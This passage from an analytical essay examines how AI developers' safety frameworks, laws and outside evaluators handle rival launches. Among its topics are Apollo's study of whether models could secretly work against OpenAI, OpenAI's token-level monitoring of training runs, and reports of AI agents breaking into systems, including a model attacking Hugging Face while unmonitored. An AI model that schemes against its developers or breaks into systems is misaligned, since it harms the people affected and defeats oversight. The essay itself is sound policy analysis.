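OpenAI has no grounds for using the clause if a rival launches first with comparable safeguards. The clause also covers safeguards rather than tests, so OpenAI would still have to evaluate the model.

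But the framework doesn't set how long an evaluation must last. Every covered model goes through automated tests, while slower work, such as expert attacks or laboratory studies, takes place if the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing and their help is "available and feasible". OpenAI updated the framework in 2025 partly because it was releasing models more often and needed routine tests quick enough to fit that schedule. It planned to check those tests with occasional deeper studies.

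In ordinary reviews, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge this publicly. A careless release by another company could therefore make OpenAI's model look more acceptable without OpenAI invoking the clause.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the exception for Astra, since it justified that launch by saying its own safeguards were good enough. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. Instead, it was still revising the rules for Critical models when it had to apply them to Astra. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it named Astra as Critical, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because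 the document no longer fitted its systems, as Constantin reported.

### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

Anthropic used to make stronger safety commitments than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. An earlier passage, which PC Gamer quotes, required Anthropic to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. The promise didn't depend on what other companies did.

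Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise, and Anthropic issued four more versions by 8 July. The July version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own because the overall risk depends on every developer. It argues that if a careful company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

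Anthropic added that no rival had yet forced it to make this choice, but it gave up the promise because the situation seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Some commitments remain, but they depend on where competitors stand:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close to one | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
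| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their measures, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind or ahead | No specific commitment |

Anthropic's own list ends with the third situation. It leaves out the fourth, in which pressure to launch is greatest and which a single careless competitor can create. The standard for a "highly capable" model is also demanding. Either the model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Even then, the first commitment applies only while a significant lead lasts, and leads in general ability have recently lasted about seven weeks.

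Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it can still pause in any circumstances, and it seems to have used this freedom when it delayed pretraining that November. Under its policy, the chief executive and one responsible officer can normally decide to go ahead. But if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (which can appoint most of the board) must both approve. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and how this affected its decision.

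In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic has basically replaced hard barriers to release with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. But thezvi also credits Anthropic with admitting this openly, which is better than quietly changing the rules just before a launch.

Google DeepMind also wrote, in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, that its measures would protect society only if all relevant developers offered similar protection, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others did. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this wording sets no minimum for Google's safeguards.

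### Do such clauses lower everyone's standards?

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause soon after it appeared. Clauses like this could let one careless company lower the standard for all the others. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests. If the third company releases a High model, such a clause could let the first two drop to just above 60%. OpenAI's clause also doesn't specify when OpenAI would have to restore its safeguards if the third company improved.

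OpenAI's second condition is meant to prevent this, and the reasoning is sound for some dangers. A criminal who wants help with a cyberattack will use whichever capable model refuses least. If a capable model that rarely refuses is already available, strict refusals by other models may annoy honest customers without stopping many criminals.

The argument doesn't work for accidents, because one company's accident doesn't replace another's. If two companies each have an independent 5% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one is 9.75%. If one company relaxes its safeguards and its risk doubles, that chance rises to 14.5%. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were accidents of this kind. A rival's poor control of its agents gives OpenAI no reason to control its own less carefully, so the second condition should rule out relaxing those safeguards.

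Anthropic's argument concerns influence rather than substitution. A careful company that falls behind may have less say in how the technology develops. But almost any company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, none will stop. The race models contain a similar problem, since a team that copies a careless rival becomes careless too.

These policies can also spread higher standards. Anthropic's third commitment is to copy a rival's better safeguards, and its second rewards competitors who can show that they are careful. Both depend on evidence that outsiders can check, which disclosure laws could help provide.

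### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to protecting testing time. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply and indicates that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. This isn't a legal minimum, and a developer can argue that a particular test needed less time. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, with exceptions. None of this changes when a rival releases a model, although a company in a hurry has a reason to use the flexibility.

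California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 and mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and says how much outside evaluators were involved. The act doesn't require a set number of testing days or an outside audit. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

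The duty to follow a published framework could make a company's voluntary promises legally binding, depending on which document contains them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance documents. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, each company can still change its more ambitious promises at will.

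New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports rather than a fixed testing period. Disclosure laws like these still apply when a rival launches first, but a company can comply by truthfully reporting that its tests were short.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has less legal force. Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, it sets up four layers of oversight but relies on self-regulation, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls. The accord has no penalty for a company that skips an assessment to match a competitor's launch, though the company would risk embarrassment.

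States can also sue after something has gone wrong. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes his claim that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If such suits succeed, they will make careless releases more expensive, but they come too late to extend testing of models already released.

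Rules that set deadlines can also reduce the quality of testing. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and found that the delay had improved the results. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, explaining that the old schedule had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This is unusually direct evidence that a deadline can weaken safety testing at an AI company, though this deadline came from a safety rule rather than a competitor or a product launch. A minimum period such as the EU's 20 days avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to finish early.

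### Evaluators who work inside the company

In his September essay, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on their task, the evaluators may see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

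Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Unlike tests before release, these projects aren't tied to a launch date, so a rival's announcement shouldn't shorten them.

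But this access falls short of what Altman promised. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which carries an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that such arrangements have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen them.

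Apollo will publish two reports. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo needs either OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof for anything it learns from employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

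These terms would make it harder to hide a rushed decision, but they don't let Apollo prevent one. OpenAI's leadership still decides when to release a model, and a report that arrives months later can affect only the next decision.

Anthropic's policy on outside review has a similar limit. Anthropic asks reviewers of its regular risk reports to comment within 30 days, which is longer than METR, Apollo or the UK AI Security Institute has recently had to test a model. But the reviewers only see a written report, and Anthropic can act before they finish. The policy requires a full public review when the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that outsiders can't judge it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also demand a review at other times, but this review may be private.

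### OpenAI's stricter requirements

OpenAI has also made its own reviews more demanding. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it.

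By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It had already cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra six days after its rival Anthropic released Opus 5.5, though having a successor on the way made that easier.

Some of the new precautions also cost money every day. OpenAI now checks every token that its most capable models process during reinforcement learning and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. This adds about 20% overhead, so OpenAI needs roughly six machines for work that a competitor without such monitoring could do with five. Pachocki said the model that attacked Hugging Face had been running without this monitoring because the company underestimated the model. The attack is a strong reason to keep the monitoring, but OpenAI imposed the requirement itself and could relax it.

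### Common limits and antitrust waivers

Rules that apply to every developer would reduce this temptation. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that companies agree not to develop models beyond certain limits until they can understand and monitor them better. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

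He suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is

perplexity = e^(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicts perfectly has a perplexity of 1. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. Developers can calculate perplexity during training, so a limit on it could apply long before anyone sets a launch date. Such a limit would also be more precise than a requirement to make a strong argument for safety.

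For their scores to be comparable, the companies would need to use the same text and divide it into tokens in the same way, or adjust for the difference. A company could also stay within the limit and make its model more capable by other means. OpenAI noted in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning can add abilities with less training than before. Pachocki allowed for this by also proposing other measurements, but these could be harder to agree on.

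Altman supported the proposal and added that developers should have shared ways to evaluate models and challenge each other's safety cases by the time the models are first used. Without that addition, a limit on capability would still let two companies race to release permitted models with as little testing as before.

Such an agreement could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei therefore asked the US government for a legal waiver to let AI companies cooperate voluntarily until regulation arrived. With a waiver, they could discuss a common minimum testing period without fear of prosecution for doing so.

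But a waiver would only allow companies to make promises to each other. It wouldn't penalize a company that broke one or bind a competitor that never joined. If a company outside the agreement launched first, the others would again have to decide whether to wait. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI should slow down by themselves if they thought it important. They did so for some weeks in 2026, but Anthropic explicitly declines in its policy to promise that it would continue alone. A slowdown that would make a company lose its place in the market would require someone with the power to enforce the same rule on its rivals.
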